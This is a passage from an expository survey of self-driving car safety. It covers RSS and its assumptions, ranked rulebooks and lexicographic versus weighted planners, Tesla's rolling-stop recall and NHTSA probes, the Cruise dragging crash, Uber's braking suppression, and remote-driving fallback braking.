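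In 2024 IEEE published a separate guide that includes methods for choosing the values. An amendment to the standard has been approved and is awaiting publication, according to the working group's page, *WG*. Both versions of the standard leave out errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE states that following the standard doesn't guarantee the whole system is safe.

### When the assumptions fail

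The proof is most valuable in an emergency, but emergencies are also when its assumptions are most likely to be false. Koopman and colleagues note, for example, that a boulder can fall on the road and stop the front car faster than any brakes could. The rear car's brakes can also overheat, or the car can hit ice while the one in front is on a cleared track. Intel funded the study and employed Weast, who co-wrote it, which makes the study's criticisms more credible.

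A developer can't solve this by always assuming the worst, because no one would tolerate a car that left the gap needed for ice even on a warm summer day. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), where the front car can brake at up to 1 g, about 10 m/s². The rear car needs 40.5 metres if it can be sure of braking at 0.6 g or more, but 695 metres on ice, where it can be sure of only 0.05 g.

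The assumptions give some protection when only one of them fails. In the worked example, a rear car that holds its speed for a second and then brakes at 8 m/s² stops within 45 metres, so its 56.5-metre gap would keep it from hitting even a front car that stopped dead. But if ice limits its braking to 1 m/s², it needs 220 metres to stop, and it has only 156.5 if the front car brakes gently at 2 m/s². RSS therefore protects well against a driver ahead who brakes unusually hard, but poorly against conditions that reduce the car's own braking without the car detecting them.

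Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small parts, such as dry, flat roads or icy hills, each with its own parameters and proof. The car would choose the part that fits the current conditions. For example, it would switch to parameters that allow for ice before crossing a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if its sensors hadn't detected any ice. Similarly, it would slow down sharply if a ball rolled into the street, because a child might follow.

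This is a sensible improvement. *VLM-CASE* (2026) also concludes that no single set of parameters suits all conditions, and cites research in which a car adapted its RSS parameters and stayed safe as conditions changed. But the car now has to judge how likely ice or a hidden child is, as Koopman and colleagues accept. Their proof covers the car's behaviour only once it has chosen the right parameters, and that choice still depends on probability.

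### When the sensors are wrong

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that the first RSS rule, which requires a car to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, gives no protection if the car's sensors miss that vehicle.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception as a separate problem with its own solution. They propose three sensing systems based on different technologies, such as cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car treats a situation as safe only if at least two of them agree. If each system misses a danger with probability *p* per hour and raises a false alarm equally often, the probability of a dangerous error by the majority is at most

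6*cp*²,

where *c* shows how far the systems' errors coincide. For independent errors, *c* is 1.

If *c* = 1, a target of one error per billion hours allows each system to make each kind of mistake about once in 77,000 hours. Developers could therefore test the systems separately on roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion.

This saving depends entirely on *c*, which is very hard to measure. If errors are independent, any two systems will miss the same danger about once in 6 billion hours. After 100,000 hours without a joint miss, a developer would know only that joint misses happen less often than about once in 33,000 hours. So RSS avoids the problem of mileage for the planner but not for the sensors.

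Mobileye replies that different sensors fail for different reasons. Radar works in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while cameras handle metal objects but struggle in bad weather. In fog, a camera might miss a car while lidar detects one that isn't there, which is a different kind of error. The car would also drive slowly in such conditions. The sensors' differences make coinciding errors less likely, but physical arguments alone can't establish a rate of one in billions of hours.

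Keeping a safe distance also doesn't help when a car detects everything around it but misinterprets the situation. A Waymo can drive into an empty closed lane or past a stopped school bus without being too close to anyone. RSS is about collisions, and it would need additional rules to prevent most of the behaviour that led to Waymo's recalls.

### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

In RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if they failed to make the proper response. Hasuo sees this as a way to settle liability, since a manufacturer could show that its car had followed the rules. That would remove an uncertainty that discourages companies from deploying self-driving cars. But it also means a car can hit someone while doing everything RSS requires.

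Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe one such case. A car follows another on a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and the front car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. Even if the rear car reacted instantly and braked at 10 m/s², it would need about 45 metres to stop. They don't require this distance because drivers often leave less. If the car has only 30 metres, it hits the stationary vehicle at about 62 km/h, but it isn't responsible because it was entitled to assume that the driver in front was also keeping a safe distance.

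Mobileye's rules for hidden pedestrians are more troubling. A car passing a parked vehicle may assume that nobody behind the vehicle will suddenly cut into the car's path, which is roughly what the girl in Santa Monica did. The rules allow this assumption because traffic would barely move if cars had to expect a running child behind every parked vehicle. But a careful driver outside a school at drop-off time wouldn't make that assumption, and a court applying ordinary negligence law wouldn't have to accept it.

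Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, found another gap when they translated some of the rules into a formal logic of obligations. Because a car checks its distance to each road user separately, it has no duty to prevent crashes between others. It could brake repeatedly until the car behind brakes hard and a third car runs into it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that RSS lets a car help cause an accident it could easily have avoided.

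Mobileye could answer that the third driver must have been following too closely, since nobody crashes if everyone obeys the rules. That is correct, but human drivers often follow too closely, and a self-driving car has to share the road with them. Conversely, *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a car helps other people by departing from the proper response.

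The fifth rule is Mobileye's best reply to the charge that RSS is only about blame. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 20 m/s and another driver cuts in 12 metres ahead at 10 m/s. With the parameters of the worked example, the safe gap would be about 75 metres, so the other driver has cut in recklessly and would be responsible for a crash. The fifth rule still requires the self-driving car to brake or steer to avoid the crash if it can. UN Regulation 157 has a similar requirement, and its formula for cut-ins would also require the car to avoid this crash.

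The fifth rule applies only if the car can escape without breaking its obligations to anyone else. Suppose a child runs into the road and the car can't stop in time, but could miss the child by moving half a metre to the left and scraping the car beside it. The child's life matters more than a scrape on another car, but RSS doesn't allow the swerve because it has no way to rank one collision as worse than another.

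## Ranking rules that cannot all be obeyed

Most conflicts between rules are less dramatic than a choice between hitting a child and scraping another car. A driver stuck behind a broken-down lorry can cross a solid line, mount the pavement or block the road until a tow truck comes, but each option breaks a rule. If engineers write every rule as a hard constraint, the car's planning software will reject all three options.

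Engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv, dealt with conflicting rules by ranking them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method, which the company used in its own cars.

### Rules as measures of violation

In a rulebook, a rule is a function *r* that gives every possible outcome *x* a number *r(x)*. An outcome includes the movements of the car and of everyone around it. Zero means the car obeys the rule, and a larger number means a worse violation. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the number could be the time the car spends above the limit multiplied by its greatest excess speed. For a collision with a person, Censi and colleagues suggest the kinetic energy that passes into the person's body, so braking reduces the violation even when the car can't avoid hitting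 someone.

The rulebook also ranks some rules above others. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less.

Suppose a car is going too fast to stop for an obstacle in its lane, and the only way round is across a double line:

| | Collision rule | Double-line rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lane | 1 | 0 |
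| Cross the line | 0 | 1 |

Crossing the line is worse under the double-line rule but better under the collision rule. The collision rule ranks higher, so the car crosses. Without a ranking between the two rules, neither path would count as better.

Censi and colleagues leave some rules unranked on purpose. In another of their examples, a car comes up behind a stationary vehicle and can stay stuck behind it, squeeze past within the lane, cross the lane line to leave a proper gap, or cross the line on a longer route. The top rule is not to get stuck, and the bottom rule is to keep the path short. The two rules in between, staying in the lane and keeping clear of obstacles, are not ranked against each other. All three ways past the vehicle beat staying stuck, and the short route across the line beats the long one. The rulebook doesn't rank squeezing past against crossing the line, so each manufacturer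 can choose. When the team tested both rankings on its research car's planner, the planner kept to the lane when lane keeping ranked higher and crossed the line when clearance did.

This would let a regulator fix a few priorities after public debate and leave manufacturers to fill in the rest. Censi and colleagues prove that a manufacturer can rank two unranked rules, merge two equal ones or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any preference the regulator fixed. Their production software had about 15 rules. They estimate that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. They consider only the placement of human safety at the top to be beyond dispute.

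One ranking may not suit every vehicle. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, sorts rules into groups so that developers can reorder whole groups at once. For an ambulance on duty, developers can rank progress above rules about road layout, which lets it briefly drive against traffic.

### Less harm or less fault

Censi and colleagues also tested what their planner does when it can't avoid a crash. They gave it false input showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, both approaching at 1 m/s. One was driving the wrong way in the car's lane, and the other was correctly in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h), and the team limited its braking to 3.5 m/s².

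The planner scored each crash by the car's speed on impact. When it ranked all collisions equally, the car swerved around the wrong-way vehicle and hit the one in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. When it treated collisions that were the car's own fault as worse than those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle.

On these figures, a car that braked in a straight line would hit the wrong-way vehicle at about 4.1 m/s. If swerving added one metre of braking distance, the car would be travelling at about 3.4 m/s on impact, with about a third less kinetic energy. But swerving would also shift harm from the driver who caused the danger to one who was driving properly. Germany's ethics rules, if read as a ban on redirecting danger, would also require the car to stay in its lane.

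The dilemma is artificial, because with ordinary emergency braking of 8 m/s² the car would have stopped in under six metres and hit nobody. Impact speed is also a crude measure of harm, since it leaves out how many people are in each vehicle. But the test shows that, with the same planner and the same information, the car hits a different person depending on where engineers rank one rule.

A strict ranking can put fault first or harm first, but it cannot give fault partial weight, and neither order is satisfactory in every case. If fault comes first, a scrape at 1 m/s that is the car's fault counts as worse than a head-on crash at 15 m/s that someone else causes, although the car has 225 times as much kinetic energy in the second. Censi and colleagues say that their fault ranking fully captures the idea behind Mobileye's rules, so the same objection applies to those rules. If engineers instead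 ranked injuries above fault, fault would matter only when two crashes had exactly the same expected injuries, which almost never happens.

### A strict ranking and a weighted sum

If every rule has its own place in the ranking, the result is a lexicographic order, in which a lower rule matters only when the higher ones are tied. Words in a dictionary are ordered this way, with the second letter mattering only if the first letters match. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a weighted sum corresponds to the opposite case, in which all rules have equal rank.

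In an invented example, a car is behind a delivery van that will take ten minutes to unload. The lexicographic planner ranks collision risk first, delay second and the solid centre line third. The weighted planner adds 100 points for each one-in-a-million chance of a collision, one point for each second of delay and 20 points for each second over the line.

| | Collision risk, per million | Delay | Time over the line | Weighted cost |
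|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 2.0 | 600 s | 0 s | 800 |
| Pass slowly across the line | 2.1 | 5 s | 4 s | 295 |
| Squeeze past in the lane | 20 | 0 s | 0 s | 2,000 |

The weighted planner passes slowly. The lexicographic planner waits because waiting has the lower collision risk, 2.0 compared with 2.1, and it would wait however long the van stayed. Over ten million such encounters, waiting would prevent one collision and cause about 190 years of delay in total.

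The problem extends beyond vans. At any given moment, staying still is often very slightly safer than moving off, and the planner gets the same result each time it recalculates, so a car that strictly minimised its collision risk might never leave the kerb.

But the weighted planner will take a serious risk to avoid a long enough delay. Suppose steady oncoming traffic rules out passing slowly. Once the expected wait exceeds half an hour, squeezing past incurs fewer penalty points than waiting, although it is ten times as risky. The developer can raise the weight on risk, but a long enough delay will always outweigh it, whereas the lexicographic planner never accepts more risk to save time.

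### Tolerances and thresholds

One fix is to treat small differences in risk as ties. With a tolerance of 0.5 per million, waiting and passing slowly tie on risk. The planner then passes slowly because that is quicker than waiting, but it still does not squeeze past.

The tolerance brings trade-offs back, because within it the car will accept extra risk for any benefit, even saving one second. If the car used the full tolerance once a mile, it would have an extra 0.5 collisions per million miles. For comparison, Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in total.

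Treating small differences in risk as ties can also leave no best path. Suppose three paths have risks of 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8 per million, and each is quicker than the one before. The middle path beats the safest because they tie on risk and it is quicker, and the riskiest beats the middle one for the same reason. But a difference of 0.8 is too large to count as a tie, so the safest beats the riskiest, and every path loses to another.

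The planner can avoid the circle by comparing every path with the safest one available. It then chooses the middle path. But if something blocks the safest path, which the planner wasn't going to take anyway, the riskiest path now ties with the middle one on safety, and the planner chooses the riskiest path instead.

A fixed threshold works better. The developer scores a path's collision risk as zero if it is below, say, 3 per million, and otherwise as the amount above that limit. Waiting and passing slowly then both score zero, squeezing past scores 17, and the ranking cannot form a circle. If every path is above the limit, the planner still picks the one with the lowest risk. The Munich planner's ceiling on acceptable risk works in much the same way. The drawback is that reducing risk further below the limit doesn't improve a path's score, so somebody has to decide how much risk to ignore.

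Near-ties matter most when outcomes are uncertain, because two paths almost never have exactly the same probability of a crash. Censi and colleagues' method compares known outcomes. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks* and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) extend it to risk.

The same difficulty arises when engineers use a ranking to grade a car's driving. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) describe a test that fails a path if their software can find a better one. They acknowledge that a path would fail even if the alternative were only slightly better, which could make the failure rate undesirably high. They suggest adding a "provisional pass" for further review, but someone would again have to judge which differences are small.

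### Planners built on rankings

Ranked rules are also hard to compute with. A planner by Xiao and colleagues, some of whom worked at the self-driving company Motional, first searches for a path that obeys every rule. If there is none, it allows violations of the least important group of rules, then of the next group, then of both, and so on. With *N* groups, it may have to try 2^*N* combinations.

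*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by turning the ranking into a single score. A path earns points for each rule it satisfies, and each rule is worth slightly more than twice as many points as the one below it. With six rules, the top one is worth about 65.9 points and the other five together about 63.3, so satisfying the top rule always outscores satisfying all the others. A bonus for how comfortably the path meets the rules breaks ties but is too small to change the order.

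The team, mostly at the chip company Nvidia, ranked avoiding collisions first, then not crossing a solid line, then not crossing a dashed line, with speed rules at the bottom. In simulation, the car came upon a stationary vehicle in its lane:

| Situation | What the car did |
|---|---|
| Too fast to stop, gap in the next lane | Crossed the dashed line |
| Too fast to stop, no gap | Crossed the solid line onto the shoulder |
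| Slow enough to stop | Stopped, breaking the minimum-speed rule |
| Vehicle blocking only part of the lane | Drove past without breaking any rule |

The researchers used the same settings in every scenario, whereas developers often have to retune a weighted sum when a new situation produces odd behaviour. Computing each plan took about a tenth of a second on a powerful desktop computer. However, they tested only a handful of scenarios, and the planner had exact information about how the other vehicles would move.

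Because this score mainly counts whether a path passes or fails each rule, a tiny difference in clearance can't override everything else. But when every path fails the collision rule, a large difference in severity can count for too little. Suppose one path ends in a light collision and crosses a dashed line, while another ends in a severe collision and stays in its lane. Both fail the top rule, and the second earns about 16 more points for not crossing the line. The first can gain at most about two points for its collision being less severe, so the planner chooses the severe crash. Censi and colleagues avoid this by measuring how badly a path violates each rule.

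The standard way to follow a ranking is to minimise violations of the top rule, then of the second without making the first worse, and so on down. A planner that does this can settle on a poor path early, because it ignores the lower rules while it works on the higher ones. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a weighted sum of all the rules and gradually shrinks the weights of the lower ones during the calculation.

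The researchers compared the two methods in traffic simulated from Waymo's public data, using five rules and replanning every tenth of a second. The methods tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenarios, and the new one violated every rule less on average. In two of the other 33, the standard method drove off the road and stopped. The researchers also built 15 versions of a scenario in which a car cuts in and brakes to join a traffic jam. The standard method stayed behind the jam every time. The new one changed lanes in 14 versions, and its result ranked higher in 13.

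That score of 13 out of 15 depends on the researchers' decision to ignore differences below 0.001 on each rule. Averaged over all 15 versions, the new method violated the collision rule more than the standard method did (0.0038 compared with 0.00006). Applying the rule ranking strictly to those averages would favour the standard method, even though it left the car stuck.

The ranking isn't strict inside the planner either. Penlington and colleagues prove that their weights reproduce it in the limit, but each plan stops after 480 steps, when a unit of violation of the collision rule counts only 2.2 times as much as a unit of the next rule and 22 times as much as a unit of the lowest. The balance between rules also depends heavily on how the engineers scale each one. In practice this is a weighted sum with well-chosen weights, and it performed better than the method that followed the ranking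 step by step.

### Rules in planners that learn from human drivers

All these planners start with rules written by engineers. As Veer and colleagues note, other developers train a neural network on recorded human driving. The network learns how people behave, including how they break the law. If most of the recorded drivers roll through stop signs, it will learn to do the same. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys ways of adding rules to automated driving. It cites research on systems that monitor whether a car is driving legally and on one that uses a language model to look up the relevant regulations. Developers can add a rule during training, at the step where the software chooses among the network's proposed paths, or in a separate check at the end.

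During training, they can penalise violations. Suppose human drivers cross the line at a stop sign at an average of 2 m/s. A network that simply copies them will learn that speed. If the developer adds a penalty with weight *λ*, the network looks for the speed *v* that minimises

(*v* − 2)² + *λv*²,

which gives *v* = 2 / (1 + *λ*). With *λ* = 1 the car rolls through at 1 m/s, and with *λ* = 9 at 0.2 m/s. This penalty never produces a complete stop, however large the weight. A penalty of a different shape could do so in this simple case. But a network only approximates what it has learned, so training alone can't guarantee that it will stop at an unfamiliar junction. A penalty in training is a soft constraint, and nobody can read its effect from the finished network.

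Filtering happens while the car is driving. The network proposes several paths, ordinary code removes those that break a rule, and the car follows the best of the rest. This makes the rule a hard constraint, as long as the network proposes at least one path that obeys it. If the rule requires a full stop, and each of 20 independent proposals has a 10% chance of including one, none of them will in about 12% of cases. The filter then rejects every path, and the planner again needs a ranking to decide which violation is least bad. Adding candidates from outside the network helps. Veer and colleagues, for instance, begin each plan by scoring 7,776 standard combinations of steering and braking.

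Engineers can also add a separate checker that overrides the network when its chosen path breaks a rule, as they can with Mobileye's rules. But if the sensors miss a stop sign, the checker will approve a path straight through the junction.

Censi and colleagues propose dividing the rules between the two methods. Engineers write the safety rules at the top, and the car learns less important matters from data, such as how much room local drivers leave when they pass. The researchers say the car can then adapt without ever compromising safety, even if someone tampers with the data. But the car is protected only against the dangers the top rules measure. If the top rule forbids collisions, a car that learned its passing distance from bad data could pass very close to cyclists at speed without breaking it.

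### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla deliberately relaxed a traffic law in Full Self-Driving (Beta), driver-assistance software that a person had to supervise. An optional setting let the car roll through some stop signs. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037*, the car did this only at junctions where every road had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less. It also had to be moving at less than 5.6 mph, in good visibility, and to have detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

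Consumer Reports says that Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the rolling-stop setting. Tesla filed a recall on January 27, covering 53,822 cars according to NHTSA, and then disabled the setting with a software update. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, Tesla accepted that entering a stop-sign junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision, but said it knew of no crashes or injuries. According to Insurance Journal (2022), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that there were "no safety issues" because the car only slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the way was clear.

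Musk's argument has some merit, because even at 5.6 mph, a car that responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² stops within 1.3 metres, so it could usually stop for someone it had noticed late. But 5.6 mph, the limit in the recall report, is nearly three times the 2 mph Musk mentioned, and it gives the car almost eight times the energy. Rolling through saves only a second or two, while a full stop gives the sensors more time to detect a person they have missed. A full stop also shows other people that the car is going to wait, which helps them work out who goes first at an all-way stop.

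A ranking wouldn't necessarily have prevented this. Veer and colleagues rank stopping for at least one second at a stop sign above keeping up a minimum speed, so their car stops even at an empty junction. But a high rank protects a rule only as written. A developer could write Tesla's conditions into the stop-sign rule, and rolling through would then not count as a violation.

NHTSA used its power over safety defects instead of enforcing the stop-sign law directly. The Drive notes that no federal rule covers rolling stops, although most states require a full stop. The agency later used the same power when Waymo's cars passed school buses.

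### Red lights, wrong lanes and school zones

A year later, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the software. Fortune (2023) reported that the reasons included cars failing to stop completely at junctions and not always following speed limits. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, Tesla wrote that some manoeuvres could infringe "local traffic laws or customs" and so increase the risk of a collision if the driver didn't intervene.

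On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened a broader investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most are about cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. In six of the crashes, a Tesla had entered a junction against a red light. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

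There is about one report for every 50,000 cars, but this is a poor measure of how often the cars break the law, because many violations end without a crash or a complaint. On December 3, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) how many miles its cars had driven with the software on, which would help the agency calculate a rate. By then it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, some of which may describe the same incidents.

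In January 2026, Tesla told NHTSA that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, and the agency extended the deadline for some answers to February 23 (NHTSA, 2026). The agency doesn't appear to have reached a conclusion. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026) reports that it has upgraded a different investigation of Tesla's software, which concerns poor visibility.

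Tesla chose to let its cars roll through stop signs, but nothing in the document that opened the 2025 investigation suggests that it chose to let them run red lights. Some cars may have misread the signal. Others stopped for the red light and then drove on, which could be a fault in recognising the signal or in deciding how to respond. A ranking of rules helps only with decisions, because a planner that receives the wrong colour will apply the wrong rule.

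NHTSA is also examining whether drivers had enough warning to intervene, because Tesla's defence of supervised software depends on a person catching its mistakes, which doesn't always happen. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's data show that driver assistance was on, but not whether it was Full Self-Driving or the older Autopilot.

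Tesla's robotaxis use an automated driving system, so they can't rely on a supervising driver in this way. On October 9, 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that they exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) puts the fleet at about 1,000 cars and lists four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes. The agency has not yet decided whether to open a full investigation. If the allegation is true, the cars may have missed the signs, followed a setting that allows some speeding, or learned to speed from human drivers. Tesla could correct a setting as quickly as it disabled rolling stops, but learned behaviour would be harder to remove because no single line of code produces it.

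## Safe defaults that caused harm: stopping, pulling over and waiting

Designers give a self-driving car a default response for when it breaks down, hits something or can't interpret a scene. Usually the car stops, pulls over or waits for advice. These defaults work well nearly every time, but each can do harm in a situation the designers didn't plan for.

### Why designers want a simple fallback

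Most fallbacks aim for a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite its name, the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest risk available. A car that stops across the entrance to a fire station could qualify.

A fallback has to work even when part of the car has failed. A report published by Cruise (2024) shows how the company ranked malfunctions on a five-level scale, with simpler responses for cars that had lost more of their functions. At the first two levels, the car could finish its shift or drive back to base. At the third, it pulled over at the side of the road. At the fourth, a secondary system slowed it gradually and steered it away from places such as intersections. At the fifth, the car had lost its main driving functions and stopped quickly in its lane.

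Simple responses are also easier to test. Engineers can measure how reliably a car stops on a test track, but they can't stage every crash after which the car might have to choose between stopping and pulling over.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

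Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. This timeline comes from Exponent's review, with times measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph, while the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph in the next lane |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead |
| −0.25 s | The car, now at 19.1 mph, begins to brake and steer right |
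| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over with the woman underneath |
| 5.8 s | The software registers a mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault and begins another stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest about 20 feet further on, after reaching 7.7 mph |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided the first impact. Even drivers who expect a hazard take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond, and the woman landed in the lane only 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. The car could have stopped in time only if it had braked the instant she landed.

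Koopman replies that the danger was visible earlier. While the woman was crossing its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted she would be out of the way when it arrived. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it checked only for conflicts with its own path. A careful driver who saw someone stranded in the next lane might have slowed down before anything happened.

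The case against the second movement is much stronger. Cruise's software selected its response based on the type of object hit, the place of impact and the likely severity. A frontal collision with a person would have triggered an emergency stop. But just before the impact, the lidar sensors could detect little of the woman except a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software located her beside the car, classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over.

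A map error then contributed to the car's movement. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover was supposed to end, but its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so it drove on to find somewhere better to stop. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

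According to Koopman, remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, and one of them reported seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing bumps. But the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again. The wheel-speed monitor then stopped the car, which could otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The monitor couldn't recognise a person, but it limited the harm from a more sophisticated response that was based on a wrong assessment of the situation.

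### How rare the fault was

Cruise recalled 950 driving systems in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed a month after the crash. The new software would have kept the car stationary. Cruise estimated that, without it, a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen again once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

That is between 0.01 and 0.1 per million miles, compared with 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in Waymo's cities. At the low end, the fault would hardly affect a fleet's crash rate, but at the high end it would add almost half the human rate if every such collision caused a serious injury. Cruise could estimate the frequency only to within a factor of ten, so an average was a poor guide to how much the fault mattered.

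Cruise had driven a little over five million miles by then. By its own estimate, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between 5% and 39%. At that rate, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does now, would have one every 2.5 to 25 weeks on average. Yet Koopman reports that Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian through such an impact. After the crash, the company needed about three weeks of simulation and data review to estimate the risk. It could have done much of that work beforehand if someone had thought of the situation.

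Under the safer rule, a car that hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist would always stay where it is until someone has checked on the person. This would have delayed traffic very little. Waymo's cars have had 24 injury crashes with such people in 271.3 million miles. Even if each crash had blocked a lane for an hour, the total would be 24 hours over several years of driving. False alarms and harmless contacts would add to that, but staying put would still be the better choice even if only total harm mattered.

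Cruise's response made the fault harder to see. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company focused on showing that the Nissan had caused the first collision. According to the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, the company played or tried to play the full video for regulators without pointing out that the car had moved again. Although the Nissan's driver was to blame for the first collision, any car in Cruise's fleet could have repeated the pullover. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, and the company paused its driverless cars everywhere two days later.

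### Uber's one-second delay

Five years before Cruise's car acted too soon after a collision, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, waited too long to act before one. On the evening of March 18, 2018, the Uber car was travelling at 45 mph with an operator in the driver's seat when Elaine Herzberg, 49, pushed a bicycle across the road ahead. The car hit and killed her. The federal investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), examined the software and Uber's supervision of its operators.

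The software classified Herzberg at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that after each change the car treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into its path. It only detected the emergency when it was about a second away from her.

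Uber's engineers had programmed the car to hold back emergency action for one second at this point, to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. They called this "action suppression". Such a delay hardly matters when a hazard is far away, but here it used up nearly all the time that was left. A car at 45 mph covers 20 metres in a second. If it had braked at 7 m/s² over that distance, it would have slowed to about 25 mph, with 70% less energy on impact.

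Braking for false alarms can injure people. In August 2024, Cruise recalled 1,194 driving systems because they could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind (Vehicle Safety Recalls, *Software may cause unexpected braking*, 2024). If a car's software raised 1,000 false alarms for every real emergency, and one hard stop in 5,000 seriously injured someone, braking for every alarm would cause 0.2 serious injuries per real emergency. That would be worthwhile if braking prevented a death or serious injury in more than a fifth of those emergencies. With 10,000 false alarms per real emergency, it would cause two serious injuries, and suppressing the alarms could look better on average.

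But a car with that many false alarms isn't ready to drive without another safeguard. Uber relied on the operator, but its system wasn't designed to alert her when it determined that emergency braking was needed, Just Auto reported from the preliminary federal findings. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking because the Volvo's radar could have interfered with the test sensors. The operator took hold of the wheel less than a second before the impact and braked only afterward.

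Investigators found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also criticised Uber for rarely checking on its operators and for removing a second operator from the car, according to METRO Magazine. Uber could have designed the car to brake gently during the one-second suppression period, or to sound an alarm immediately. Either would have limited the harm from a mistaken detection while ensuring that the car still responded in a real emergency.

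### Braking when the connection drops

Some companies are developing cars that a person drives remotely over a radio link. If the link fails and the car can't drive itself, the obvious default is to brake to a stop. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, argue that this rule could cause more crashes, because a driver behind sees no reason for the car to stop.

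They took about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of a straight city street, each with one vehicle following another. In simulation, the front car lost its connection and braked at 3.41 m/s², a fairly ordinary rate for a human driver. The driver behind reacted after a fixed delay and then braked equally hard. The researchers repeated this with the front car braking half as hard:

| Reaction time of the driver behind | Collisions, normal braking | Collisions, gentler braking |
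|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1.0 s | 8.1% | 1.1% |
| 1.5 s | 27.4% | 6.2% |
| 2.0 s | 49.0% | 19.1% |
| 2.5 s | 65.1% | 37.4% |

When two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap equal to its speed multiplied by its driver's reaction time. The middle column therefore shows roughly how many people follow too closely for a given reaction time. Better brakes don't help much if both cars have them. With a more elaborate driver model and a one-second reaction, 8.7% of scenes ended in a collision, compared with 10.3% when both cars braked at 6.5 m/s².

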